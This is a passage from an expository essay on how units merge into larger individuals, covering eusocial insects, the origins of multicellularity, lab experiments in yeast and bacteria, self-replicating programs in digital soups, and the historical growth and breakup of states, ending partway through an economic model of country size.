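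*Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality* (Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues, 2008) tested the prediction about mating on 267 species of ants, bees and wasps that live in colonies with workers. Such colonies arose independently nine times in these insects, and the researchers had mating data for eight of those lineages. Using family trees, they inferred that the first colonial females in all eight had each mated with a single male. Heavy multiple mating came later, and only in lineages whose workers had already lost the ability to mate and start their own colonies.

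E. O. Wilson, the founder of sociobiology, objected in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* that the study lacked data on many lineages that never formed colonies. The objection is fair, because if most solitary bees and wasps also mate once, single mating would turn up at the origin of colonies whether or not it mattered. West and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that many birds and mammals that mate with several partners cooperate in raising young, but none has made a full transition.

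Theorists also disagree about whether single mating is necessary. In the simulations in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs 2011), helping often spread faster when females mated with several males, because a more varied brood was more likely to include at least one helper. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* questions the assumption that workers' eggs replace the queen's male and female eggs equally. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* combines a model with field measurements from the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. It finds that helping could in principle have evolved when females had two or even three mates, but at the measured productivity, only when they had one. Single mating is therefore probably a strong aid to forming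 colonies, but not a logical requirement.

The evidence on bodies is cleaner. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 168 species whose cells live in groups. Some groups form when daughter cells stay attached to their mother, so all the cells are clones, while others form when separate cells gather. Nine of the 12 lineages with clonal groups now have species that can live only as multicellular organisms, compared with none of the five lineages whose cells gather. If the way groups form made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many types of cell.

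High average relatedness may not be enough for a permanent merger if strangers can still join the group. Relatedness in slime moulds can reach 0.98, yet they have never merged permanently. The environment also matters. In *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020) found that all eight lineages that became multicellular in water formed clonal groups, compared with two of the six on land, possibly because currents scatter cells that detach. Life in water could therefore directly explain part of the pattern. Clonality still seems to matter in its own right, since fungi are one of the two land lineages with clonal groups and the only land lineage to become fully multicellular.

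### Making it happen in a flask

Experiments can show parts of a merger taking place, which comparisons between species can't. Brewer's yeast normally lives as single cells. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that one mutation stops daughter cells from separating, producing a branching cluster shaped like a snowflake. When the cluster grows too crowded, a branch snaps off and founds a new one. Every cell in that branch descends from the single cell at its base, so the cells in the new cluster are usually genetically identical. Because this process keeps sorting mutants into separate clusters, the yeast needs no mechanism for policing them.

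For years, William Ratcliff's laboratory has selected such clusters for size by growing the yeast each day, letting it settle in a tube and breeding from the clusters that sink fastest. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj et al., 2023) reports the first 600 days. Yeast that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, about 20,000 times larger than their ancestors and 10,000 times tougher. Their cells grew longer and their branches became entangled, so a cluster held together even when many of its bonds broke. Clusters of yeast that depended on scarce oxygen grew only about six times larger. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta et al., 2025) covers the first 1,000 days. Within the first 50 days, the cells evolved a doubled genome, which is normally unstable but persisted for the next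 950.

Large clusters solve some problems without evolving anything new. Cells deep inside should starve, but *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* shows that a large cluster's metabolism changes the density of the surrounding liquid enough to create currents that carry food inwards. The paper also describes the clusters as undifferentiated, meaning they have no specialised cell types. The yeast has formed groups and largely avoided conflict, but it hasn't yet evolved parts that depend on each other.

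Groups that form when separate cells come together have more conflict among their members. Driscoll and Travisano (2017), in *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, evolved another yeast whose clusters also stick to one another. This made them sink faster and outperform clusters that stayed apart, but it also let fast-growing single cells attach and be carried along. Admitting outside cells can therefore improve a group's performance while leaving it further from becoming an individual.

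Paul Rainey's laboratory used cheats to help groups reproduce. It studies *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form a floating mat in an unshaken tube. Some mutants produce a glue that holds the mat up, where oxygen is plentiful, but making it puts each cell at a disadvantage, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of multicellularity*. Other mutants, the cheats, stop making glue, multiply faster and eventually sink the mat. In 2014 Katrin Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues bred whole mats under two regimes. In one, they removed the cheats and started each new mat from a glue-maker. In the other, they used the cheats as seeds, so a mat left descendants only if it produced cheats and those cheats later produced glue-makers again. When a mat failed, they gave its tube to the offspring of a successful mat.

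Only the second regime produced something like development. One lineage evolved a genetic switch that flipped cells between the two types, making the cheats the equivalent of eggs. Its mats became better at reproducing while its cells became worse at growing. Hammerschmidt and her colleagues described this as the fitness of the group "decoupling" from that of its cells. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which several of them co-wrote, corrected that description. If group size is stable, a group's reproductive success and that of its cells must be equal when measured over the same period. Evolution instead changes traits, such as growth rate, and the trade-offs between them.

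In both the yeast and the bacteria experiments, people chose which groups would reproduce, which limits them as evidence that cells merge unprompted. But natural conditions can have a similar effect. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* gives the example of reeds in a pond. If one mat of cells can form around each reed and occasionally seed another mat, the spacing of the reeds makes the mats compete as wholes before the cells have evolved a way to reproduce as a group.

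The process doesn't require living cells. In *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, Moreno and Ofria (2021) let self-copying computer programs spread across a grid. Each program could keep its copies in its own group or expel them to start another. Programs evolved that shared resources with their group and held back from overwriting fellow members. In one strain, self-destruction caused 15% of deaths. But the researchers gave the programs the ability to recognise members of their own group, which real cells have to evolve.

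### Levin's account

The explanations so far rest on what natural selection favours, but Michael Levin, who regards even single cells as agents, starts from how they communicate. A cell alone pursues only small goals, such as keeping its own chemistry within bounds. When cells connect through channels that pass electrical and chemical signals, each responds to conditions far beyond its own membrane, and the network can pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as growing a limb to the right length. Levin measures a self by the size of the largest goal it can pursue. He sees cancer as the reverse process, in which a cell loses contact with the network, its goals shrink to its own survival and growth, and it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

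If signals between cells hold the body's plan, researchers should be able to change what the body builds by rewriting the signals without changing the genes. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025) quote this prediction from Levin and Richard Watson in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*.

Levin's laboratory has done this with flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a fragment. The researchers cut worms into pieces and briefly exposed the pieces to a chemical that blocks the channels between cells. About a quarter grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, the worms regrew two heads, although their genes were unaltered. In another experiment, the laboratory gave frog embryos cancer-causing genes, and some tadpoles developed growths resembling tumours. Adding ion channels that restored a more normal voltage made the growths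 rarer, even though the cells still produced the cancer-causing proteins. In healthy tadpoles, changing the voltage of certain cells made pigment cells multiply and invade other tissues without any mutation.

The flatworm result shows that signals can store a body plan, and regrowth after injury resembles the behaviour of ants that find a way round an obstacle. The claim that this shows tissues have goals is more contentious. The philosopher Fred Adams and other critics of attributing cognition to simple organisms argue that a system can process information without thinking about anything. A biologist could describe the same worms as a chemical and electrical system with two stable states, one for each body plan, and predict the regrowth equally well. Tumour-like growths in tadpoles are also very different from human cancers.

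Evolutionary biologists can explain cancer without mentioning goals. According to Bourke, a tumour's mutations are absent from the body's eggs and sperm, so selection within the body can favour cells that harm it. Some tumours have become independent lineages. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), which also asks whether humans and AI could form a new individual, cites cancers that spread from animal to animal among dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish and have evolved over many generations. These cells are reproducing for themselves again, which fits Levin's picture of a retreat but also follows from natural selection alone.

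The two accounts are compatible, because selection explains why cells came to cooperate and signalling explains how they do it. Fisher, Cornwallis and West make a similar distinction about coordination between cells that develop together. Selection also determines which signals can last. Bacteria use chemical signals to coordinate the release of substances that help them all grow. Experiments show that selection favours this signalling when neighbours are close relatives and works against it when they are not. Responding to its neighbours' signals is safe for a cell only if they are unlikely to exploit it. Levin's account would matter most in systems that don't evolve by natural selection, since it implies that connecting agents closely enough can enlarge their goals even if they are unrelated. So far, the evidence for it comes from cells that had already evolved to form a body.

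### Conditions to check elsewhere

A theory of merging is more useful if it doesn't depend on what the units are made of, and Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, set out to describe the process that way. The eight conditions below, none of which requires intelligence, restate the findings so that they also apply to firms, states or computer programs. The first two can be enough for cooperation. A lasting merger also requires that the third and fourth conditions, or the fifth, nearly eliminate conflict, and that the units become unable to leave.

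| Condition | What to check | Example from biology |
|---|---|---|
| Joining pays | Do members achieve more together than apart, after the cost of coordinating? | Clumped cells are harder to eat |
| Benefits return to those who cooperate, or to their copies | Who gains when a member makes a sacrifice? | Siblings carry the helper's genes, and *Buchnera* shares its host's fate |
| Members gain nothing by favouring themselves | Would a member benefit from taking another's place? | No in a clone, yes for a worker whose mother mated twice |
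| Outsiders can't get in | Does each group start from one source and stay closed? | Animals start from one cell, while slime moulds gather from many |
| The group can suppress the conflict that remains | Who stops cheats, and what does it cost? | Honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs |
| Whole groups compete and leave similar successors | Do groups succeed or fail as units? | Bacterial mats that fail lose their place to the offspring of others |
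| Specialisation pays and closes the exit | Could a member still function alone? | Termite queens cannot, but many slime mould cells can |
| Signals connect the members, who have reason to trust them | Does changing the signals change what the whole does? | Flatworms grow two heads after a brief block |

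## Whether life shows a trend toward larger individuals

Life began as single cells and now includes redwoods, whales and termite colonies, so the maximum size of living things has clearly increased. It is harder to say whether this reflects a tendency to merge.

### Counting the mergers

The complex cell, which has a nucleus and makes up all animals, plants and fungi, arose only once as far as anyone knows. *Three Trends in the History of Life* (McShea, 2015) dates the first complex cell to about 2 billion years ago, roughly 1.5 billion years after the first bacteria, which it dates to about 3.5 billion years ago.

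Multicellular bodies arose far more often, but the count depends on the definition. Fisher and colleagues found at least 14 origins among organisms with complex cells, counting only one per group where the evidence was unclear. Niklas and Newman (2019), in *The many roads to and from multicellularity*, cite an estimate of more than 25. *Ancient reproductive modes and criteria of multicellularity* gives 50 or more, plus several dozen among bacteria and other simple cells. A stricter definition, which requires cells that signal to each other and a body form that offspring inherit, reduces the count to 11 at most. Only animals and plants meet it without dispute, according to *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*.

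Insect colonies with permanently sterile workers are also rare. *Multicellularity in animals* gives four examples: ants, termites, vespine wasps (hornets and yellowjackets) and corbiculate bees, which include honeybees and bumblebees. Hughes and colleagues also included colonies whose workers can still mate when they counted the nine origins among ants, bees and wasps. Sterile workers seldom evolve even in lineages that have long lived in groups. Rehan, Leys and Schwarz (2012), in *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees*, traced carpenter bees and their relatives to an ancestor that already lived in small groups roughly 100 million years ago. Workers that give up reproduction for life have evolved only twice among its descendants.

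| Step | Known independent origins | First appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cell | 1 | About 2 billion years ago |
| Any multicellular body | 14 to 50 or more among organisms with complex cells, plus several dozen among simpler ones | 2.25 to 2.45 billion years ago |
| Complex multicellular body | 2 to 11 | About 600 million years ago |
| Insect colony with permanently sterile workers | At least 4 | Societies in these groups are more than 65 million years old |

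McShea's dates are only weak evidence that the process is speeding up, because just one of the three gaps is short. It took 1.5 billion years to get from bacteria to the complex cell, another 1.4 billion to well-integrated multicellular organisms, and 120 million more to the first well-integrated colonies of such organisms, which belonged to small sea animals called bryozoans. Simple multicellular bodies also don't fit the sequence, since *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* dates chains of cyanobacteria to before the complex cell.

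The frequent origins of multicellularity also don't show that it is usually an advantage. Niklas and Newman point out that all single-celled organisms make adhesives, for example to cling to surfaces, so cells can stick together without benefiting at first.

### How a maximum can rise without a push

McShea stresses that the trend he describes is only in the highest level that any organism has reached. This maximum can rise even when lineages are as likely to become simpler as more complex. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering at random beside a wall, who tends to end up further from the wall because it blocks him on one side.

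In a hypothetical example, 1,000 lineages all start at level 1, the simplest possible. In each period, a tenth of the lineages at every level move up one level, and a tenth of those at every level above 1 move down one.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 period | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 periods | 820 | 170 | 10 | 0 |
| After 3 periods | 755 | 219 | 25 | 1 |

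After three periods the most complex lineage has reached level 4, but three-quarters of the lineages are still at level 1. Nothing here favours complexity, since of the 170 lineages at level 2 after the second period, 17 move up in the next period and 17 move down. If the process ran for much longer, the typical lineage would drift upwards too, because the floor blocks only downward moves. Biologists call this a passive trend. In a driven trend, moves up would outnumber moves down even among lineages well away from the floor.

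That difference can be tested. In *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life* (2007), Marcot and McShea judged the major mergers too rare for statistics, so they looked at smaller changes in how integrated the members of a group were. They used published family trees from across the tree of life to compare the rates at which integration increased and decreased. Most of their analyses found no significant difference, and in several groups decreases were more common. This is good evidence against a strong drive, but the study could have missed a weak one. It also assumes that small changes in integration behave like full mergers, which they may not if full mergers are harder to undo.

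The random-walk explanation isn't always the best one. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* tested it on the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives, which became more complex over time. A few separate shifts explained the data best, and neither a random walk nor a steady long-term push fitted them. But this complexity increased within individual animals and didn't involve several animals merging into one.

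Mergers have had large effects, but that doesn't show they were likely. Heim, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Complexity And The Size Limits Of Life*, attribute most of the increase in organisms' size over the history of life to two jumps between levels of organization, rather than to gradual growth within a level.

### Coming apart again

Many mergers have later reversed. Halictine bees evolved societies three times and lost them as many as 12 times, according to *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions*. Rehan and colleagues found at least four returns to solitary nesting among carpenter bees and their relatives. Most single-celled cyanobacteria probably descend from multicellular ancestors, and Niklas and Newman report that at least one lineage lost multicellularity and later regained it.

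By contrast, ants, termites, vespid wasps and corbiculate bees have never returned to solitary life. In the early 1970s E. O. Wilson suggested that such lineages had passed a point of no return. Workers that have lost the organs needed to mate and store sperm, for example, can no longer found a solitary lineage. That point may not be final, since *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* reports workers that mate and found colonies. Age could also explain part of the difference, because halictine societies are only about 20 million years old and some may not have had time to become permanent.

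A point of no return could produce a real trend without any drive. Suppose lineages in the example above could never leave level 3 once they reached it. Every lineage would eventually end up there or higher, even if moves up from the lower levels were no more likely than moves down. This possibility is probably the best argument that the record shows more than a rising maximum. The argument works only if merged lineages don't die out faster, or split into new species more slowly, than the others. In ants, colony size seems to make little difference. *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, which used X-ray scans of 507 species, found no link between colony size and how quickly a lineage diversified.

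So far, most lineages have not reached such a point. *Genetics of a de novo origin of undifferentiated multicellularity* notes that the maximum and average number of types of parts in organisms have risen, but that the vast majority of life forms remain simple. Merging is therefore a minority strategy when counted by kinds of organism, but it may be the majority strategy when counted by weight, because land plants make up most of the living matter on Earth. Highly social insects have also been far more successful than their few origins would suggest.

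Larger forms may never replace smaller ones, because how well a form does often depends on how common it is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Suppose that clusters of cells in a pond are safer from predators than single cells are, but compete more for the same food as they become more common. Each single cell leaves 2 descendants on average, and each cluster leaves 3 − 2p, where p is the clusters' share of the population. When clusters make up a tenth of the population, they leave 2.8 descendants each and spread. At nine-tenths, they leave 1.2 and decline. The population settles at half clusters and half single cells, where both leave 2 descendants.

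*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how selection similarly favours whoever finds an under-used resource when resources are limited, which can make a population more diverse. Small organisms also keep some advantages, such as rapid life cycles and quick uptake of nutrients, however common large ones become. Millidge's plankton and the free-riding yeast cells in Driscoll and Travisano's experiment are both cases where several forms survived competition. A larger unit can take over completely only if joining it is still beneficial when nearly everyone else has already joined.

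### Whether intelligence was the cause

The earliest mergers happened before brains evolved, so intelligence in the ordinary sense could only have caused later ones. If it did, intelligent animals should merge more often than others, and they should keep their intelligence afterward unless it helps only at the start of a merger.

The members of a larger individual tend to become simpler. McShea compared 30 kinds of animal cell with 26 protists, which are free-living single cells. Not counting a standard set of parts that he assumed every cell had, the protists averaged 5.54 types of part, the animal cells 2.77 and land plant cells 2.44. The most extreme case is the human red blood cell, which has lost all its internal structures. These counts rely on published descriptions and electron microscope images, which leave out many parts, but the omissions would have to be much worse for animals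 and plants to explain the gap. McShea proposes that specialised cells save resources by losing parts they no longer use, though he admits that there is no positive evidence for this yet.

Anderson and McShea found a similar pattern in social insects in 2001. Species with larger colonies and more castes had smaller individuals, and McShea adds that each caste typically has a narrower range of behaviour. He calls this evidence more anecdotal than the evidence on cells. The scans of 507 ant species also complicate the pattern, because species with larger colonies had workers with thinner exoskeletons, not smaller bodies. Those workers still took fewer resources to produce, but exoskeleton thickness doesn't measure intelligence.

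According to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, specialised insect castes have smaller brains, and so do social mammals that live in groups of closer relatives. They suggest that clever members are useful to a group but harder to control. For instance, a worker that finds a new way to raise her own young threatens the colony. If they are right, a nearly complete merger selects against intelligence in its members.

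The whole may still become more intelligent even as its parts lose most of their independence. A neuron could not survive alone, but billions of them make a brain. This supports the idea that merging produces intelligence more than the idea that intelligence produces merging. It also counts against blending, since agency seems to move from the parts to the whole instead of being shared between them.

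The animals best known for intelligence, such as apes, crows, parrots, dolphins, elephants and octopuses, do not live in colonies with sterile workers. Many are highly social. Bottlenose dolphins, for example, hunt together but don't give up breeding for the sake of the group. This observation covers only a few famous species and isn't a controlled comparison. Most of these animals also lack the very close kinship that merging usually requires, which could explain the pattern regardless of their intelligence.

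### The argument from symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who co-wrote the paper by Evans and colleagues, makes the best case for a drive toward merging. His essay *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (Nautilus, 2024) builds on the work of the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that evolution's great leaps come from symbiosis, when separate organisms join, as well as from small mutations. Some alliances last longer and copy themselves better than their members could alone. These alliances become common without any need for foresight, and each can then enter further alliances as a unit.

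Agüera y Arcas also connects merging to intelligence, which he defines as the ability to predict and influence the future. Partners in a symbiosis must model each other, according to *What Is Intelligence?*, the Berkman Klein Center's summary of a talk on his book of that name. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that he traces the growth of human intelligence to the time when people began to live and cooperate in societies. On that account, merging would have come before the growth of intelligence in humans too.

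His argument explains how new levels can arise, but not why most life should join them. He himself notes that complex cells did not replace bacteria and created many new niches for them, which fits a rise in the maximum level rather than a shift in most life. Symbiosis between unlike partners has also seldom produced a new level. It produced the complex cell, but the bodies and insect colonies that evolved repeatedly formed mostly from groups of relatives.

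Simulations can show whether alliances form when nobody plans them. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli filled a row of 512 computer memory cells with numbers that copied themselves to other cells by simple rules. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some numbers formed groups that reproduced together, and that parasites appeared that could copy themselves only with the help of a host. Evolution did not keep producing new forms when the same rules applied everywhere, but it went on for longer when different patches had different rules.

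In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with less structure. Their "soup" held 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. In the language they used, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The software repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves. It did not score the programs or select winners.

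Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They were rarely there from the start. Only 0.3% of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% when the researchers planted one working copier. Random mutation wasn't necessary, because about half the runs without it also ended in a takeover.

Agüera y Arcas sees this as symbiosis. Before any program can copy a whole string, short scraps of code appear that sometimes produce more code. When these scraps combine into a full copier, he calls it a symbiotic event. In one run, this happened after about 5.6 million interactions. More copiers later arose inside existing ones, and some helped their hosts survive damaging mutations.

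A later study, which Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, undercuts part of this account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that finds self-copying programs before they spread. The soup went through about 5 million programs, on average, before the first copier appeared. Drawing completely random strings took 29 million. But when the researchers made half the bytes instructions, random drawing took only 450,000, and adding one especially useful byte value to that half cut the number to 94,000. Random mutation at rates close to the soup's own could also beat the soup, but only with these hand-picked mixtures. It took at least 10 million programs with the mixture that the soup itself tends to write. The comparison was therefore not quite fair, since the researchers knew which bytes would help. Still, if interaction between programs were an exceptionally good way to find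 copiers, random drawing should not have beaten it after a simple change in the mixture of bytes.

Knierim and colleagues also tested whether copiers need to be assembled from earlier combinations. They defined a merger as the copying of neighbouring bytes that had never been copied together before, and blocked mergers that built on too many earlier ones. Copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over the soup. Mergers might therefore matter more for how copiers spread than for how they first arise. However, a program's first full copy of itself can also count as a merger under this definition, so the block may simply have stopped some programs from copying themselves.

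Whether copiers appear also depends on the language. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. None appeared in a variant where 25 bytes were enough, even after billions of executions. Copiers that the researchers planted in these soups often took over quickly, so some worlds may almost never produce a copier even though one could spread easily there.

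The main soup could not have produced a larger individual, because its strings always have 64 bytes and their number never changes. Pieces of code can combine within a string, but strings cannot join into a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Moreno and Ofria's digital organisms could form such groups, but only because the researchers had built in that ability. The programs in the soup also have no goals to give up, so their combinations are not mergers of agents.

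Copying did not lead to a single winner either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran strings in another language, Forth, on a grid where each could interact only with its neighbours. One copier quickly spread across the whole grid, but its descendants then diverged, and after 20,000 steps several versions were still competing for space.

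## Whether human societies have merged into larger agents

For most of human history, people lived in small groups whose members dealt with each other face to face. Almost everyone now lives in one of about 200 states, and the two largest have more than a billion citizens each. States are also more plausibly agents than most groups are, since they make laws, sign treaties and go to war as units. When a state absorbs an independent village, the village loses control of its own affairs, which counts as merging even if the villagers had no choice.

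### Larger and fewer

The broadest evidence comes from Seshat, a database in which historians and archaeologists record what they know about past societies. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) used it to compare 414 polities, which are independent political units ranging from villages to empires. The researchers sampled polities from 30 places around the world once per century, from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900. They collected 51 variables and combined them into nine scores: population, territory, size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of text and money.

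Polities that scored high on one of these usually scored high on the others. A single weighted combination of the nine captured 77% of the variation. Relationships found in the rest of the world predicted the scores of North American polities very well. They did badly for Southeast Asia, but the sample there had only eight polities. In most places complexity rose over time, often in sudden jumps after long periods of little change. The researchers found signs that something was driving the increase, whereas Marcot and McShea found no such drive in the history of life.

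Declines were frequent too, and the data probably make history look steadier than it was, because the sample leaves out polities that began and ended between two century marks and stops before the European empires broke up. Complexity can also outlast the state that built it. Italy had writing, texts and coins before Rome grew large, and kept them after the empire fell. Turchin and colleagues suggest that societies which keep such tools can grow back more easily, so that complexity increases like a ratchet. If so, people gain a lasting ability to organise large numbers, even though individual states collapse.

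Polities also appear to have become fewer and larger. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, that about half a million independent polities existed around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 there were 193.

A simple count of countries gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) avoids this by calculating an "effective number" of polities, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each polity's share of the world's land. If four countries have 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, the effective number is 3.0, because the land is as concentrated as it would be among three equal countries. Before the first states formed, around 3000 BC, the effective number may have been close to a million. By 1995 it was 24. On the curve that Taagepera fitted to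 the data, the effective number halves about every 365 years.

The starting figure is a guess based on the assumption that each early band or village controlled about 100 square kilometres. Carneiro's 1978 estimates, which Taagepera quotes, start much lower, at fewer than 200,000 polities around 9000 BC, and peak at 600,000 around 1000 BC. By those figures, the number of polities rose for most of the past 11,000 years, because growing villages split faster than larger units could absorb them.

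Area also exaggerates the trend, since many of the largest empires were large because they included steppe, desert and tundra. Population is a better measure of whether people have merged. By population, the effective number fell from about a thousand to about 5 around AD 100. It then fluctuated without a clear trend until 1900 and had risen to 15 by 1995. What is now China held 37% of the world's people in 1800 but only 21% in 1995, and India, now the most populous state, has less than a fifth. By this measure, people were at least as concentrated in large states 1,900 years ago as they are today.

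### What made them grow

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used the Seshat historical database to test rival explanations for the growth of states, including public goods, class struggle and war. They turned the main theories into 17 measurable predictors and compared more than 100,000 combinations of them. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, reports that the best-supported model combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

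Taagepera also gives cavalry a large role. It changed the size of states in the Middle East around 600 BC and reached China about 400 years later, when the state of Qin used it to conquer its rivals. He also credits administration. Persia sped up its messages with relay stations, and China divided authority over each province among three officials who monitored one another.

None of this requires people to have become cleverer. Inventing a bureaucracy takes intelligence, so intelligence may have contributed indirectly, but largely by helping some groups conquer and control others.

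Carneiro argues that good farming and frequent war are not enough to produce a state. The Kuikuru, a people he studied in central Brazil, got more food from their land and labour than the Inca did. Yet they lived in an independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca ruled some ten million. Villages fought each other in both regions, but in the Amazon a defeated village could move to another part of the forest. A defeated village in the valleys of coastal Peru had desert on either side, so it had to stay and submit. Victorious villages there became chiefdoms, and victorious chiefdoms became states.

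The Nile valley, Mesopotamia and the Valley of Mexico fit this account too. The Maya do not, because no desert or mountain range hemmed them in. Carneiro therefore added that rich land can attract so many people that neighbours block the way out. The addition is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. A simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also supports a role for geography. *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2022) reports that, in the simulation, terrain or farmland productivity alone was enough to explain why China stayed united while Europe split into many states.

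Conquest often produced larger societies that the conquered groups wanted to leave. In the chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia in the United States, conquered chiefs kept their positions. In about 1560 one of them stopped paying tribute, and Coosa asked visiting Spaniards to help bring the rebels back. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, replaced conquered chiefs with his brothers and sons, relying on their loyalty. Relatedness also limits conflict in insect colonies, but for a different reason.

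East Germany's parliament voted in 1990 to join West Germany, so Carneiro's claim that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily is too strong. But if most mergers were forced, they are poor evidence that agents tend to choose to merge.

### From fewer states to one

If the number of polities keeps falling, it will eventually reach one. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and control the major features of its domain. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. One of his reasons is the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to multinational organisations and regional alliances.

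The last step in that sequence is the weakest. A regional alliance covers more people than its member states do, but it usually can't tax them or stop a member from leaving. Bostrom's argument rests on more than the trend, though. He thinks better surveillance could make a singleton easier to establish, a breakthrough in AI could give one group a decisive lead, and dangers such as arms races could build support for a single authority. He also notes that cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to form.

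Extrapolations from the trend alone have given very different dates for a world state. Taagepera's curves reach a single polity around the year 4000, and he considers even a brief world state highly unlikely before about 2600. In 1978 Carneiro projected a date of about 2300, but by 2005 he was speaking of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. In 1967 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll put the chance of a world state by 2200 at 50%. He assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

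Taagepera warns that an extrapolation is not a prediction. He adds that empires used to set records by taking over nearly empty land, and almost none is left. To set a new record, a state would have to conquer or join with other established states.

A singleton could also form without its members merging. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic whose citizens pursue very different goals, and a moral code that people everywhere enforce on each other. Such a world government could be an agent while its billions of citizens remained separate agents.

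### Empires that fell and states that multiplied

Large states rarely stay large for long. Taagepera measured how long 78 major polities stayed above half their peak size, and the median was 130 years. Only 16 did so for 300 years or more. The Mongol empire covered 24 million square kilometres in 1309, but after it broke up the following year, its largest successor covered less than half that area. Spain lost more than nine-tenths of its territory between 1810 and 1830.

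The median duration of states has not changed in 5,000 years. Writing, cavalry and the telegraph let rulers build larger states, but these did not last longer. A conquered province usually keeps its own families, farms and local leaders, so it can function again as a separate society when the centre weakens. This is a major difference from ants and termites, whose workers can no longer found a lineage alone. Bostrom thinks a singleton might escape this pattern if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge, but no past state provides a test of this.

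The number of states has also risen sharply since the Second World War. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, count 125 sovereign states in 1820, 54 in 1914, 76 in 1949 and more than 190 when they wrote. Counts for the nineteenth century are uncertain because some datasets omit many independent polities in poorer regions. But Taagepera's figures show the same reversal, with the effective number of polities by area falling to 9 in 1925, when the British Empire covered a quarter of the world's land outside Antarctica, and then rising to 24.

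*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a study of settlements and polities since the Bronze Age, argues that decolonisation has only partly masked the long trend towards larger units. Its evidence includes the growth of international organisations and the succession of increasingly large leading powers, from the Dutch to the British to the United States. But the United States does not govern the countries it leads, and most international organisations depend on their members' consent, so these examples show more coordination between states rather than a merger.

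Taagepera has a better reason to doubt that the world is breaking up into many small states again. The break-up of the colonial empires left several very large countries, including Canada, Brazil and Australia, and even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics and Quebec left Canada, the effective number of states by area would stay below 30. The world is therefore much less divided than it was before the first states, but it has not moved towards a single state over the past century.

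### Why there is more than one country

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore describe a trade-off that may explain why countries stop growing. A large country spreads the cost of its government over more taxpayers, but it also contains more people who disagree about what the government should do.

Their model places the world's people evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position represents both where they live and what they want from a government. If there are N equal countries, each is 1/N long and has its government in the middle. The people at the border are 1/(2N) away from it, and the average person is half as far away, at 1/(4N). Let ga be the weight of differences between citizens, so that a person's loss is ga times their distance from the government, and let k be the cost of each government. The total cost is then

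ga/(4N) + kN

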